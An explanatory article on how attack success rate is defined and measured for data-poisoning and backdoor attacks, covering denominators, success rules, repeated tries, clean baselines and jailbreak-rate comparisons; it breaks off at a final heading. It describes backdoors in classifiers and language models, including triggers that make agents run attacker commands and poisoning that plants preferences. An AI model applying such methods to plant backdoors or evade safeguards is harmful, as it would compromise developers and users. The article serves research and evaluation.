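# Attack success rate in data poisoning: what it counts, how it depends on the number of poisoned points, and where it misleads

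## What is data poisoning, and what does attack success rate count?

Training adjusts a machine-learning model until its outputs fit a collection of examples, such as labelled photographs or pages of text, called the training data. In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters examples so that a model trained on the data misbehaves in a way the attacker wants. Each added or altered example is called a poisoned point. The attack is usually scored by its attack success rate (ASR), the fraction of test attempts in which the trained model does what the attacker wanted.

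Poisoning happens during training, unlike evasion, where the attacker alters the input to a model that has already been trained. The US standards agency NIST (2025) traces the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for recognising computer worms. Attackers have had more opportunities as models have come to need more data. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) mentions two datasets scraped from the web, with about 9 million and about 233 million entries, and notes that proper vetting is often infeasible at that size. Large language models train on text from the public web, which outsiders can easily manipulate (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*). Attackers can also introduce poisoned data through open-source datasets and outside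 data vendors, according to the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025).

### What the attacker is after

Some attackers only want to make a model worse, which NIST calls availability poisoning. In an early case, an attacker planted "spam" emails full of words from legitimate mail, and the spam filter began to block legitimate mail. A cruder method, label flipping, gives some examples wrong labels without changing the examples themselves. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) flipped a fifth of the labels in a training set of 8,000 handwritten digits, and the accuracy of a simple classifier (logistic regression) fell from 90.05% to 83.00%. In January 2026, Landymore (2026) reported in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* on an activist project with the same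 aim, which asks website owners to feed sabotaged data to AI companies' web crawlers.

A single-target attack is much narrower. The attacker picks one test example, such as a particular photograph, and tries to make the model misclassify it while everything else works as before. The attacker tampers only with the training data and leaves the photograph unaltered.

In a backdoor attack, the attacker trains a model to behave in a chosen way whenever an input contains a trigger, such as a particular pattern or phrase, and to behave normally otherwise. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, built a classifier for US street signs that recognised stop signs correctly unless they had a particular sticker on them, which made it classify them as speed-limit signs. The poisoned training points pair the trigger with the attacker's chosen label, and the model learns this association like any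 other regularity in its data. In a language model, the trigger can be a string of text. Souly and colleagues used one to make models switch from English to German, and in other experiments to make them produce gibberish.

The word "targeted" is used in two ways. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, used it for backdoors, since the attacker chooses the wrong answer in advance. NIST uses "targeted poisoning" for attacks on a few chosen test examples and lists backdoors separately, and *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) makes the same distinction. A "targeted attack success rate" can therefore refer to either kind of attack, and readers can tell which only from the description of the experiment.

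### The basic formula

ASR is a plain proportion:

ASR = successful attempts / attempts counted

Papers usually report attack success rate (ASR) as a percentage. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* gives the same formula for adversarial attacks in general, including those that manipulate the prompts of an already trained language model, so the abbreviation alone doesn't mean that anyone tampered with the training data.

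For a backdoor, an attempt is one triggered input: a test input to which the tester has added the trigger before giving it to the trained model. The attempt succeeds if the model produces the output that the attacker chose. Write f for the trained model, T for the operation that adds the trigger, t for the attacker's chosen output, and x₁ to x_M for the M test inputs. Then

ASR = (1/M) × Σ 1[ f(T(xᵢ)) = t ]

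where the bracket counts 1 if the model's output equals t and 0 if it does not, and the sum runs over all M inputs.

A single-target attack needs another kind of attempt, because one target yields only one success or failure per model. Researchers repeat the whole attack instead, with a new target and a newly poisoned model each time. Schwarzschild and colleagues averaged over 100 such trials. When they re-created an attack known as feature collision in roughly its original setting, it had a success rate of 92%, which means that 92 of the 100 trials ended with the chosen image in the wrong class. A backdoor with an ASR of 92% may involve just one model, which went wrong on 92% of the triggered inputs. (Papers differ further over which attempts they admit and what they accept as a success.)

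Attacks that aim for general degradation have no natural ASR, because the attacker has no particular output in mind that would count as a success. Researchers report the loss of ordinary accuracy instead.

### Two things called a "poisoned sample"

A backdoor attacker tampers with data twice, first by putting poisoned points into the training set and later by adding the trigger to inputs for the finished model. Much of the literature uses one phrase for both. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in the survey *Backdoor Learning*, call the training example a "poisoned sample" and the test input an "attacked sample". The benchmark suite *BackdoorBench* (2024) defines ASR as "the prediction accuracy of poisoned samples to the target class", meaning test inputs, but also uses "poisoned sample" for the contents of a tampered training set. *Pmeta-TLA* (2026), a paper on backdoors in speech classifiers,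 gives ASR as a percentage of "poisoned test samples", while its "poisoned number" is a count of training examples.

| Work | Tampered example in the training data | Test input with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | poisoning sample | backdoor instance |
| Li and colleagues | poisoned sample | attacked sample |
| *BackdoorBench* | poisoned sample | poisoned sample |
| *Pmeta-TLA* | poisoned sample | poisoned test sample |

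The denominator of a backdoor's ASR is the number of triggered inputs (right-hand column). The poison count is the number of poisoned points (middle column).

In an invented example, a developer trains an image classifier on 50,000 images, the size of the training set in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. An attacker has altered 250 of them, which is the poison count. The poison share, the fraction of the training data that the attacker controls, is 250 / 50,000 = 0.5%. After training, a tester adds the trigger to 900 fresh test images, and the model puts 828 of them in the attacker's class. The ASR is 828 / 900 = 92%.

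The 92% is the share of the 900 triggered images tried that succeeded. It does not mean that 230 of the 250 poisoned images worked, since there were 828 successes, more than three times the number of poisoned points. If the tester had tried 9,000 triggered images, there would have been ten times as many attempts but still 250 poisoned points. The poisoned points do not appear in the formula and affect the rate only through f, the model trained on all 50,000 images.

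An individual poisoned point therefore doesn't succeed or fail. A researcher could check how many of the 250 images the trained model assigns to the attacker's class, but that would measure how well the model fits its training data. In principle, a model could memorise all 250 without the trigger changing its prediction on any new image.

Poisoned points also don't contribute equally. In *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 with some poisoned images, then retrained it with more and more of those images removed. They could remove up to 40% of them with hardly any loss of ASR if they chose which ones to drop, but ASR fell from the start when they dropped images at random. So an attack can have a high ASR even if many of its poisoned points contribute almost nothing. The number of points that "worked" also has no fixed value, because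 each point's effect depends on which others remain.

Papers differ in how they calculate the poison share. Li and colleagues divide the number of poisoned points by the size of the whole training set, which is the common convention and is usually called the "poisoning rate". Xia and colleagues divide by the number of clean points only. The two methods give nearly the same result in the invented example (0.5% and 0.503%), but for a training set that is one-fifth poison, the first gives 20% and the second 25%. *Pmeta-TLA* describes the poisoning rate as a ratio to the number of *test* samples, which is either a slip or a different quantity. For text, the share also depends on whether it is measured in documents or tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes, because documents vary in length. Souly and colleagues counted tokens, and found that 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016%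 of their largest model's training data.

### Why clean accuracy stands beside it

A high ASR is easy to achieve on its own. A classifier for ten equally common classes that labels every image as the attacker's class has an ASR of 100%, but it is right on only 10% of ordinary images, so nobody would use it. Researchers therefore also report clean accuracy, which is how often the poisoned model behaves correctly on inputs without the trigger. Li and colleagues call this benign accuracy, and Chen and colleagues call it standard test accuracy.

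The second number matters because a backdoor is useless to an attacker if the victim rejects the model. Gu and colleagues imagine a customer who pays someone else to train a model, tests it on held-back data, and rejects it if the accuracy falls below an agreed level. They contrast their own attack with an earlier one on collaborative training, in which an attacker who poisoned 10% of the data could get a chosen class misclassified 99% of the time. Despite that success rate, they expected a validation set to expose the model's poor performance, so the model would probably never be used. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring (2026)* gives the same reason for pairing the two numbers, and treats a poisoning attack as meaningful only if ASR goes up and clean behaviour does not get worse.

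Khan and Abusaqer's experiments show that ASR can be high even when clean accuracy barely changes. Besides flipping labels, they planted a backdoor in the same digit data, using a small white square in the corner of the image as the trigger. At a poison share of 20%, the backdoor lowered the logistic regression model's clean accuracy by a quarter of a point, from 90.05% to 89.80%, compared with seven points for label flipping, while ASR reached 98.84%. A random forest classifier had an ASR of 100% at a share of 5%, and its clean accuracy rose from 94.75% to 94.80%, or one more correct answer on the 2,000 test images. The models are small and the trigger is conspicuous, so these success rates may not carry over to harder settings, but they do show that good clean accuracy is not evidence of clean training data. A developer who checks only the ordinary test score would probably notice the flipped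 labels but would have no reason to suspect the backdoor.

The definition needs some adaptation for language models. In the English-to-German experiment, Souly and colleagues defined ASR as the percentage of outputs that switched language when the trigger was present, and clean accuracy as the percentage that did not switch when it was absent. This version of clean accuracy measures only whether the backdoor stays inactive without the trigger, so a model could score 100% and still write worse English than before.

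Reporting the pair goes back to the first backdoor papers. NIST credits *BadNets* with the first backdoor poisoning attack and describes the work of Chen and colleagues as concurrent. In *BadNets*, Gu and colleagues stated the attacker's two goals, which were to keep accuracy on the customer's validation data and to change the output when the trigger is present. Chen and colleagues, who worked on face recognition, turned much the same goals into named metrics. They defined attack success rate as the percentage of backdoor instances that the model assigns to the target label, and they wanted accuracy on untouched test images to stay close to that of a model trained without poison. They reported success rates above 90% with about 50 poisoned points in a dataset of some 600,000 images.

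Their third metric, the success rate with a wrong key, was less widely adopted. If the trigger is one pair of glasses, a stranger wearing a different pair should not pass as the target person, so this rate should be 0% for an effective attack. Unlike the third metric, the other two can miss cases where things that only resemble the trigger also activate the backdoor. Eight years later, Souly and colleagues tested for this problem with a metric they call near-trigger accuracy, the share of outputs in which the model stays in English when the prompt contains a phrase similar but not identical to the trigger.

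## Which attempts are counted, and what counts as success?

The ASR formula doesn't define an attempt or a success, so researchers have to define both. Their choices can change the result more than the attack does. In an example below, the same model scores 10%, 19% or 90% depending on these choices.

### Which inputs go into the denominator

A tester can add the trigger to every test input, or can first set aside the inputs that already belong to the attacker's target class. The formula in *CatBack* (2025), a paper on backdoors in models for tabular data, averages over all triggered inputs without excluding any. Under such a formula, if the attacker wants every picture labelled "frog", a picture of a frog that the model labels "frog" counts as a success. On a test set with ten equally common classes, a perfect classifier that was trained without poison and ignores the trigger would have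 an ASR of 10%, because a tenth of the pictures show frogs.

With the formula as written, a perfect clean model's score equals the target class's share of the test set, which can be far from 10%. One of the *CatBack* datasets, on credit-card fraud, has a class ratio of 99.8% to 0.2%. A perfect clean model would score 99.8% on it if the attacker's target were legitimate payments and 0.2% if it were fraud.

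The free score matters less for strong attacks. Write q for the target class's share of the inputs and A for the success rate on all the others. If the model keeps every triggered target-class input in its own class, then

ASR over all inputs = q + (1 − q) × A

With ten equal classes, counting inputs from the target class as successes barely changes the rate for an attack that works on 92% of the other inputs, raising it to 92.8%. It nearly triples the rate for an attack that works on 5% of them, raising it to 14.5%. The effect is smaller with more classes. Chen and colleagues worked with the faces of 1,283 people, and with equal numbers of photographs, each person would account for less than 0.1% of them.

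Some definitions exclude the target class through their wording. *Pmeta-TLA* counts samples that the model "misclassifies" as the target label, so a frog correctly labelled "frog" doesn't count. In other papers, the starting value can be a clue to whether the target class is included. In *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), both reported success rates start from 0.1 on two ten-class image datasets, which is the value random guessing would give. A later score of 0.391, the lowest in those experiments, is therefore less impressive than it would be on a scale that started from zero.

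A narrower denominator contains only images from the source class, the class the attacker wants the model to misclassify. Armory's *Poisoning* (2022), the documentation of a software package for testing attacks and defences, defines ASR as the percentage of source-class examples that the model misclassifies as the target. This suits an attacker who wants the model to misclassify only stop signs as speed-limit signs.

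The following table uses an invented example. A test set has 100 images in each of ten classes, and the tester adds the trigger to all 1,000. The backdoor works on 90 of the 100 source-class images. It has no effect on images from the other classes, which the model classifies correctly.

| Triggered inputs counted | Attempts | Successes | ASR | ASR of a perfect clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
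| All | 1,000 | 190 | 19% | 10% |
| All outside the target class | 900 | 90 | 10% | 0% |
| Source class only | 100 | 90 | 90% | 0% |

A rate of 10% can therefore describe either an unpoisoned model that makes no errors or a backdoor that works on 90% of the images the attacker cares about. The 90% is the right figure for the stop-sign attacker, but for an attacker who wants the trigger to work on any image, the right figure is 10% and the attack has mostly failed.

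The term "target class" has two meanings, which makes it harder to tell which attempts are counted. In Armory's documentation, it is the label that the attacker wants. *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* (Souri, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) uses it for the class of images that the attacker wants misclassified, which Armory calls the source class. A tester using Armory's meaning may therefore leave out "target-class images", while a tester using the other meaning may count only those.

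*Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) restricts the denominator in another way. It counts only inputs that the poisoned model classified correctly without the trigger, so that ordinary mistakes are not counted as effects of the backdoor. But this makes the denominator depend on the model. On the same test set, the rate would cover 95% of the inputs for a model with 95% clean accuracy but only 60% for a model with 60%, so the two rates would be measured on different inputs.

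Even "all triggered inputs" can cover a wide or narrow range of inputs. Chen and colleagues tried two kinds of backdoor on face recognition. In one, the trigger was a pattern such as a pair of glasses, and the triggered inputs were any faces wearing it. In the other, the trigger was a single photograph, and the triggered inputs were copies of it with slight random noise. The second kind needed only 5 poisoned points, compared with about 50 for the first, but it had to work only on near-copies of one picture.

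### One model or many

An attempt can be just one part of an input. Object detectors draw a labelled box around each object they recognise in a picture, and *AnywhereDoor* (2025) divides the number of successfully manipulated boxes across all images by the number of boxes the attack targeted, so pictures with many boxes weigh more. If an attack manipulates all 20 boxes in one street scene and fails on five pictures with a single box each, it has succeeded on 20 of 25 boxes (80%) but on only one of six pictures (17%).

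*CIS-BA* (2025), on object detection in video, counts frames instead. Its trigger is an interaction between two objects. The paper reports one success rate for frames in which the detector mislabels the person and another for frames in which it misses the person. When the attack targets both a person and an umbrella, a frame counts only if both attacks work, whereas counting boxes would give partial credit if only one did. *CIS-BA* also reports a false trigger rate, the share of frames without the trigger in which the attack still activates.

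The largest difference in unit is between backdoor scores, which count many inputs to one model, and single-target scores, which count many repetitions of the attack. Souri and colleagues tested both kinds of attack in the same paper and gave the scores different names. "Poison success" is the percentage of cases in which the trained model gives a chosen image the intended wrong label, averaged over ten randomly selected pairings of a target image with a class to poison. "Attack success rate" is the rate at which a model mislabels triggered images of one class, averaged over ten trials.

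| Poisoned images in CIFAR-10 | Single-target attack ("poison success") | Backdoor ("attack success rate") |
|---|---|---|
| 25 (0.05%) | 30% | 35.28% |
| 50 (0.1%) | 70% | 47.71% |

These success rates count different things, so they don't show that the single-target attack overtakes the backdoor once the attacker doubles the amount of poison. The single-target attack has one outcome per pairing, so 30% means that three of ten chosen images ended up in the intended class, and the score can move only in steps of ten points. The backdoor's 35.28% is an average of ten rates, each covering many images.

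The two scores also mean different things to an attacker. A backdoor with an ASR of 50% works on about half of the inputs that carry the trigger, so an attacker whose first input fails can try another. A single-target attack with a success rate of 50% has an even chance of failing completely, and if it does, the attacker has to wait until the victim trains again.

### The rule that decides success

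The simplest rule for a classifier counts an attempt as a success if the model predicts the attacker's chosen label. Chen and colleagues also required the model to give that label a probability above 0.85, and treated anything less as "not sure", because security-critical systems often require a minimum level of confidence. If a model assigns 95 of 100 triggered faces to the target person but exceeds 0.85 for only 80 of them, its ASR is 95% under the simple rule and 80% under theirs.

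They did not apply the threshold to their wrong-key rate, so a match below the threshold counts against the attack when the trigger is wrong but does not count as a success when the trigger is right. Both choices make the attack look worse, which is a cautious way to evaluate one's own method, but the two percentages then use different rules.

An untargeted backdoor attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label. *CUBA* (2025) also calls this score ASR and counts a success whenever the predicted label differs from the true one. Under that rule, a clean classifier with 90% accuracy that ignores the trigger has an ASR of 10%, because its ordinary errors count as successes. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* excludes these errors by counting an untargeted success only when a correct prediction becomes incorrect. *BadBone* (2026) uses "ASR" only for targeted attacks and calls the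 untargeted score the misclassification rate.

The rule also matters when a model outputs several labels at once. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* requires the complete set to match exactly in this case. This is strict for targeted attacks, which must produce exactly the labels the attacker chose, but lenient for untargeted attacks, since changing one label makes a correct answer incorrect.

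*CUBA* has a second version of its attack, which succeeds only if the wrong label falls within a chosen range of classes. The paper also defines a "dispersibility score", with a maximum of 1, for how evenly the wrong labels spread over those classes. With ten possible classes, an attack that sends every input to the same class gets the worst possible score, which is 0.7 by the paper's formula. A reader who assumes that the scale starts at 0 would mistake this for a fairly good result.

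Generated text has no predicted label, so researchers have to check it for some other sign of success. A change of language is among the easier signs to check, and Souly and colleagues used it in their English-to-German experiment. For their gibberish attack, they measured how improbable the text was, which gives a degree rather than a yes or no. Opinions are harder to check. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) trained language models on short, ordinary-looking answers from another model instructed to love a particular entity, such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom. They had filtered out open references to the entity, but the newly trained models still came to favour it. Their main attack has no trigger and no single target, so an attempt consists only of asking the model a question.

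They gave each model about 50 versions of the prompt "Name your favourite ..." and scored the answers under two rules. The *specific mentions* metric counts answers that name the entity itself. The *neighbourhood mentions* metric also counts answers that mention related terms. It accepts "christian" or "orthodox" for Catholicism; Bush or Coolidge for Ronald Reagan; Lenin, Putin or Khrushchev for Stalin; and Ireland for the UK. The scores below are for two of the models they trained, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the open model OLMo-2. Both were trained on data containing poisoned answers written by Google's Gemma-3.

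| Entity | GPT-4.1, specific | GPT-4.1, neighbourhood | OLMo-2, specific | OLMo-2, neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 80% | 84% | 42% | 92% |
| Reagan | 84% | 84% | 74% | 82% |
| Stalin | 16% | 47% | 2% | 8% |
| UK | 44% | 52% | 10% | 20% |

The choice of rule makes little difference for Reagan, but it nearly triples the rate for Stalin on GPT-4.1 and more than doubles it for Catholicism on OLMo-2. Draganov and colleagues interpret higher neighbourhood scores as a sign that the poison shifted the model's sentiment in general, not only towards one name. That is reasonable, but the broader shift is a side effect, and an attacker who wanted to promote Stalin in particular would gain little from a model that answers "Lenin". The gaps are also hard to compare across entities because some lists are broader than others. "Christian" covers far more of the plausible answers to a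 question about religion than "Ireland" does for a question about countries.

In some cases the broader rule gives the lower score. GPT-4.1 Mini scored 76% for specific mentions of Reagan and 70% for neighbourhood mentions. After the researchers used another model to paraphrase the poisoned answers as a defence, GPT-4.1 scored 60% and 44%. In the published code, the neighbourhood check accepts every answer that the specific check accepts, so it could not give a lower score on the same answers. The two scores most likely come from separately generated answers, in which case chance can move a rate by quite a few percentage points.

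A model might also name an entity more often without liking it any better. Draganov and colleagues therefore added a third metric, *negative mentions*, which uses questions about the model's least favourite religion, leader and so on. GPT-4.1 named Stalin in 36% of these answers after training on clean data from Gemma-3, and in none after training on the poisoned data. So the poison did more than make the model likelier to name Stalin, even though the specific score was only 16%.

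Compliance is another common criterion for language models. For backdoors meant to make a model answer harmful requests, *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) counts any triggered output that is not a refusal as a success. This includes confused or useless replies, which would not count if the reply had to help with the request. Researchers may judge outputs by hand, with a list of phrases or with another language model, and all three methods produce errors.

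### When one success in several tries is enough

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can fail once and succeed the next time. A tester can sample one answer per prompt, or sample several and count the prompt as a success if any answer succeeds.

Suppose that each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. A single try fails with probability 1 − p, and k tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is what remains:

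1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model misbehaves in 1% of its answers (p = 1%) and gets 32 tries (k = 32), the chance that all tries fail is 0.99^32, or about 72.5%, so the chance of at least one success is about 27.5%. With 100 tries, that chance rises to 63%, although the model is the same. Some evaluations of AI agents use scores such as Pass@32, which count a success if at least one of the tries succeeds.

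A developer can use the one-try rate to estimate how often a triggered prompt will produce the bad output. The 32-try rate is more relevant if an attacker can repeat the prompt freely and needs only one success. If a paper gives a percentage without the number of tries, readers can't tell what it measures.

Putting an average rate into the formula also gives the wrong answer when prompts have different success rates. Two models could both have a one-try rate of 1%. In the first, every prompt has a 1% chance of success, so the 32-try rate is 27.5%. In the second, one prompt in a hundred always succeeds and the rest never do, so the 32-try rate is still 1%. The correct method is to apply the formula to each prompt separately and then average the results.

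The formula is often useless for poisoned image classifiers. A typical trained classifier gives the same image the same label every time, so an attacker who wants another try needs another image. Even then, the tries are not independent, because they all go to the same model. Suppose poisoning works completely in half of all training runs and not at all in the other half, so the average ASR is 50%. The formula would give a 99.9% chance of at least one success in ten tries, but an attacker facing one of the failed runs will never succeed, however many images they try.

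### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, offer a general way to think about these choices. They write about jailbreaks, which get an already trained language model to comply with harmful requests. They think jailbreak papers, which routinely compare success rates to argue that one method is stronger or one model safer, often draw conclusions that the numbers do not support.

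Their argument rests on the statistical distinction between an estimate, which is the number an experiment produces, and an estimand, which is the quantity in a wider population that the number is meant to measure. They give the example of a medical trial in which 65% of patients survive for three years on a new treatment and 40% on the standard one. Doctors care about the trial because of what it implies for other patients. If the 65% were a two-year rate and the 40% a three-year rate, the comparison would be worthless, and adding more patients would not help.

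For a success rate, a threat model fixes the estimand. In their definition, this has three parts:

- **success criteria**, which state exactly what kinds of output count as undesirable;
- **a goal distribution**, the population of harmful requests from which the test prompts are supposed to come;
- **conditions**, such as the attacker's resources, information and constraints.

Evaluators also have to choose how to combine several tries at a request into one result. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the name "attack success rate" is misleading here, because the rate usually measures the fraction of *goals* the attacker achieved, not the fraction of individual attacks that worked.

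Two rates can then be compared if it makes sense to compare their estimands (conceptual coherence) and each experiment measures its estimand (measurement validity). A large sample cannot make up for the lack of either.

Their main example of incoherence is a published comparison of two jailbreak methods on the model Llama 2 13B Chat. Generation Exploitation had a success rate of 89%, and Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) had 31%. GCG searches for a string of characters to append to the request, and the testers sampled one answer using the string it had found after 500 steps. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control the model's randomness. The testers sampled 8 answers under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, and judged only that answer. The 89% is therefore roughly the chance that the best of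 392 answers succeeds, while the 31% is the chance that a single answer does. By the formula above, a request with a 1% chance per answer would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time.

We therefore can't tell from the 89% and 31% figures whether GCG is the better method. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test that would also give GCG 392 tries, using strings from different steps of its search.

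They also tested how much the settings themselves contributed by sampling 49 answers per request under each setting, using the same 100 requests on the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat. The one-try success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest levels of randomness, while the best-of-49 rate rose as randomness increased. More randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it for others from almost zero to slightly above zero, which is often enough to produce a success in 49 tries. In another test, they repeated unaltered harmful requests 50 times each on the 7B model at high randomness, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on that model. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they make it unlikely that the sophisticated method adds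 much.

Validity can fail even when the estimands match. The earlier study had reported success rates above 80% for "political activities" that OpenAI's policy prohibited. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten prompts behind that figure and found that complying would clearly break the policy for only one, while seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless. An attack that got a model to answer all ten would have a very high success rate, even though few of the answers might violate the policy.

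The authors set aside attacks that work through a model's weights or through fine-tuning, since these need a different set-up. Applying the framework to data poisoning is therefore an extension that they do not make themselves. The main thing to add is training, because a poisoning attack acts on a model that does not yet exist. Write f_r for the model that comes out of training run r, and s for the success rule, which gives 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. With T(x) for a triggered input, as before, the estimand for a backdoor is

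P[ s( f_r(T(x)) ) = 1 ]

over a population of runs and inputs. For a single-target attack there is no T, and the probability runs over target images and fresh runs. An experiment that trains one poisoned model and tests it on 10,000 inputs has a large sample of inputs but a sample of one from the runs.

The list of conditions also grows to include the poison count, the poison share, the victim's type of model and the strength of the trigger at test time. Chen and colleagues found that success rates rose when they made the trigger more visible in the test images, without changing the training data. The type of model can matter just as much. With 50 poisoned images, Souri and colleagues' backdoor had an ASR of 47.71% when the victim used the same network design that the attacker had used to prepare the poison. The ASR fell to 39.64% on a larger network of the same family and to 12.62% on an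 unrelated one, VGG11. All three figures are correct, but they apply to attackers who know different amounts about the victim's model.

Some comparisons in the same paper meet the first requirement. With 25 poisoned images, the new backdoor attack scored 35.28% and an older one, Sleeper Agent, scored 13.44%. Both figures are for CIFAR-10, with the same network design, the same limit on how far the attacker may alter each image and the same kind of average, so the difference is evidence about the attacks. The 30% for the single-target attack with the same number of images measures a different quantity, so its closeness to 35.28% doesn't show which kind of attack is more dangerous.

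## How much of the measured rate is caused by the poison?

A model trained without poisoned points will sometimes give the attacker's chosen answer to a triggered input. The baseline rate is how often this happens, and the poison can account for only the amount by which the poisoned model's rate exceeds it.

An unpoisoned model can score a "success" for several reasons. It may make an ordinary error unrelated to the trigger. The trigger may also damage the input, as when rewriting a sentence as verse garbles it so badly that the model can't classify it reliably. Or the trigger may change the right answer. If the rewrite turns a positive review into a negative one, a model that labels it "negative" is correct, but the attack success rate still rises.

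### Clean and poisoned models on the same inputs

*Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) measured the baseline for three backdoors in text classifiers. One was a text version of BadNets, which inserts fixed words that a filter can often detect. The other two were "stealthy" attacks, whose trigger is a property of the whole sentence. The style attack rewrites a sentence in a style such as poetry, and the syntactic attack paraphrases it into a particular grammatical structure.

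For each attack, they trained one model on clean data and another on a version of that data in which some sentences carried the trigger and the attacker's label. They then gave both models the same triggered test sentences. The table shows the results for BERT, a widely used language model, on SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative.

| Attack | ASR of the clean model (baseline rate) | ASR of the poisoned model | Difference |
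|---|---|---|---|
| Style ("Poetry") | 79.45% | 93.35% | 13.90 points |
| Syntactic | 25.46% | 98.18% | 72.72 points |
| BadNets | 8.92% | 100% | 91.08 points |

All three attacks have similar success rates on the poisoned models, but the clean model already gave the attacker's label to 79% of the poetic sentences. The BadNets baseline is about what ordinary mistakes would produce, since BERT models in the same paper's defence experiments got roughly 9% of unaltered SST-2 sentences wrong.

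To find out why the poetry baseline was so high, Shen and colleagues measured how improbable each poetic test sentence was and flagged 21.1% of them as unlike the training data. Even if the clean model gave the attacker's label to all of these, they would account for only about a quarter of its "successes". Some of the others occurred because the rewriting changed the sentence's meaning. For example, one rewritten sentence reads "this is the lame horror, but it is lame", so the attacker's label, negative, is correct.

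Baselines vary by model and dataset, so the baseline from one experiment can't be used for another. With the same syntactic attack on SST-2, an LSTM (an older type of network) had a baseline of 47.59%, nearly twice BERT's. On a dataset of offensive language, BERT's baseline for that attack was only 3.76%.

*Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* counts only inputs that the poisoned model classified correctly without the trigger. That restriction would not solve the problem, because a sentence that the model misclassified only because of the rewrite would still count as a success for the poison.

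### Subtracting the baseline

Shen and colleagues proposed reporting the difference between the two models, which they call the attack success rate difference (ASRD):

ASRD = | ASR of the poisoned model − ASR of the clean model |

Both rates come from the same triggered test set. The vertical bars remove the sign of the result, so poison that lowered the rate by ten points would get the same score as poison that raised it by ten. Keeping the sign would avoid this.

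ASRD has a more serious limitation, which is that a high baseline leaves little room for improvement. No attack could have scored more than 20.55 points with the poetry trigger, because the clean model was already at 79.45%. An alternative, which is not in the paper and serves here only as an illustration, is to divide the increase by the room that was left:

(poisoned − clean) / (1 − clean)

This gives about 68% for the style attack, 98% for the syntactic attack and 100% for BadNets. If the poison never turned a success into a failure, the result is the share of the inputs resisted by the clean model that the poisoned model did not resist. The syntactic attack is more than five times as strong as the style attack by ASRD, but less than one and a half times as strong by this measure.

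ASRD measures how much an attacker gains by poisoning the data. For the poetry trigger the gain is small, because rewriting the sentence would have worked four times out of five on an unpoisoned model. Shen and colleagues argue that an attack of this kind should be judged against evasion attacks, which need no poison. The adjusted figure is more useful for judging how well the model learned to associate the trigger with the label, and 68% suggests that it learned a good deal.

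A difference can also be small because the poison did very little. When Shen and colleagues poisoned BERT on a hate-speech dataset, the four style triggers they tried raised the rate by between 0.18 and 1.49 points, from baselines of 89% to 91%. The adjusted figures, which allow for the limited room above the baseline, are also low, at 2% to 13%. They left this dataset out of their defence experiments because they did not think the result could count as a backdoor attack.

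### Which papers report a baseline

Not all recent papers report the success rate for an unpoisoned model. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) defines ASR from the poisoned model's outputs alone, so a paper can follow the definition without training a clean model. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) also uses SST-2 and counts negative reviews that the model classifies as positive when they contain a trigger phrase. Its results table lists success rates of 98% to 100% and clean accuracies of about 91%, but no success rate for an unpoisoned model. Because the trigger is a short inserted phrase, the missing baseline is probably closer to the 9% for BadNets than to the 79% for poetry.

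*Thought-Transfer* (2026), which studies models that reason step by step, reports a success rate of 0% with clean data and over 80% when 2% of the data is poisoned. Because the clean-data rate is 0%, there is no baseline to subtract from the measured rate.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained language models of three sizes from scratch on data that was 0.1% poison, then turned them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor was meant to make an agent run a command chosen by the attacker. With the more effective of two triggers, the largest model did so at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of the prompts. The unpoisoned baseline models never produced the command, with or without a trigger.

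Hu and colleagues also tested the poisoned models without the trigger. The command appeared in 0.0% of samples on a standard set of ordinary requests, and in at most 0.06% on trigger-free versions of the prompts for the less effective trigger. These rates are per sample, while the main results allow 32 tries. By the formula for repeated tries, 0.06% becomes at most 1.9%, compared with the 10.5% that the less effective trigger achieved on the largest model. That gap is still large, but much smaller than the gap between 10.5% and 0.06%.

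The baselines differ so much because some outputs are easier to produce by accident. A clean agent has practically no chance of producing a particular command containing the attacker's web address, while a clean sentiment classifier has only two labels to choose from, one of which is the attacker's. A missing baseline therefore matters most when the attacker wants an output that models often produce anyway, such as a common label, a popular opinion or compliance with a request.

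### When the judge makes mistakes

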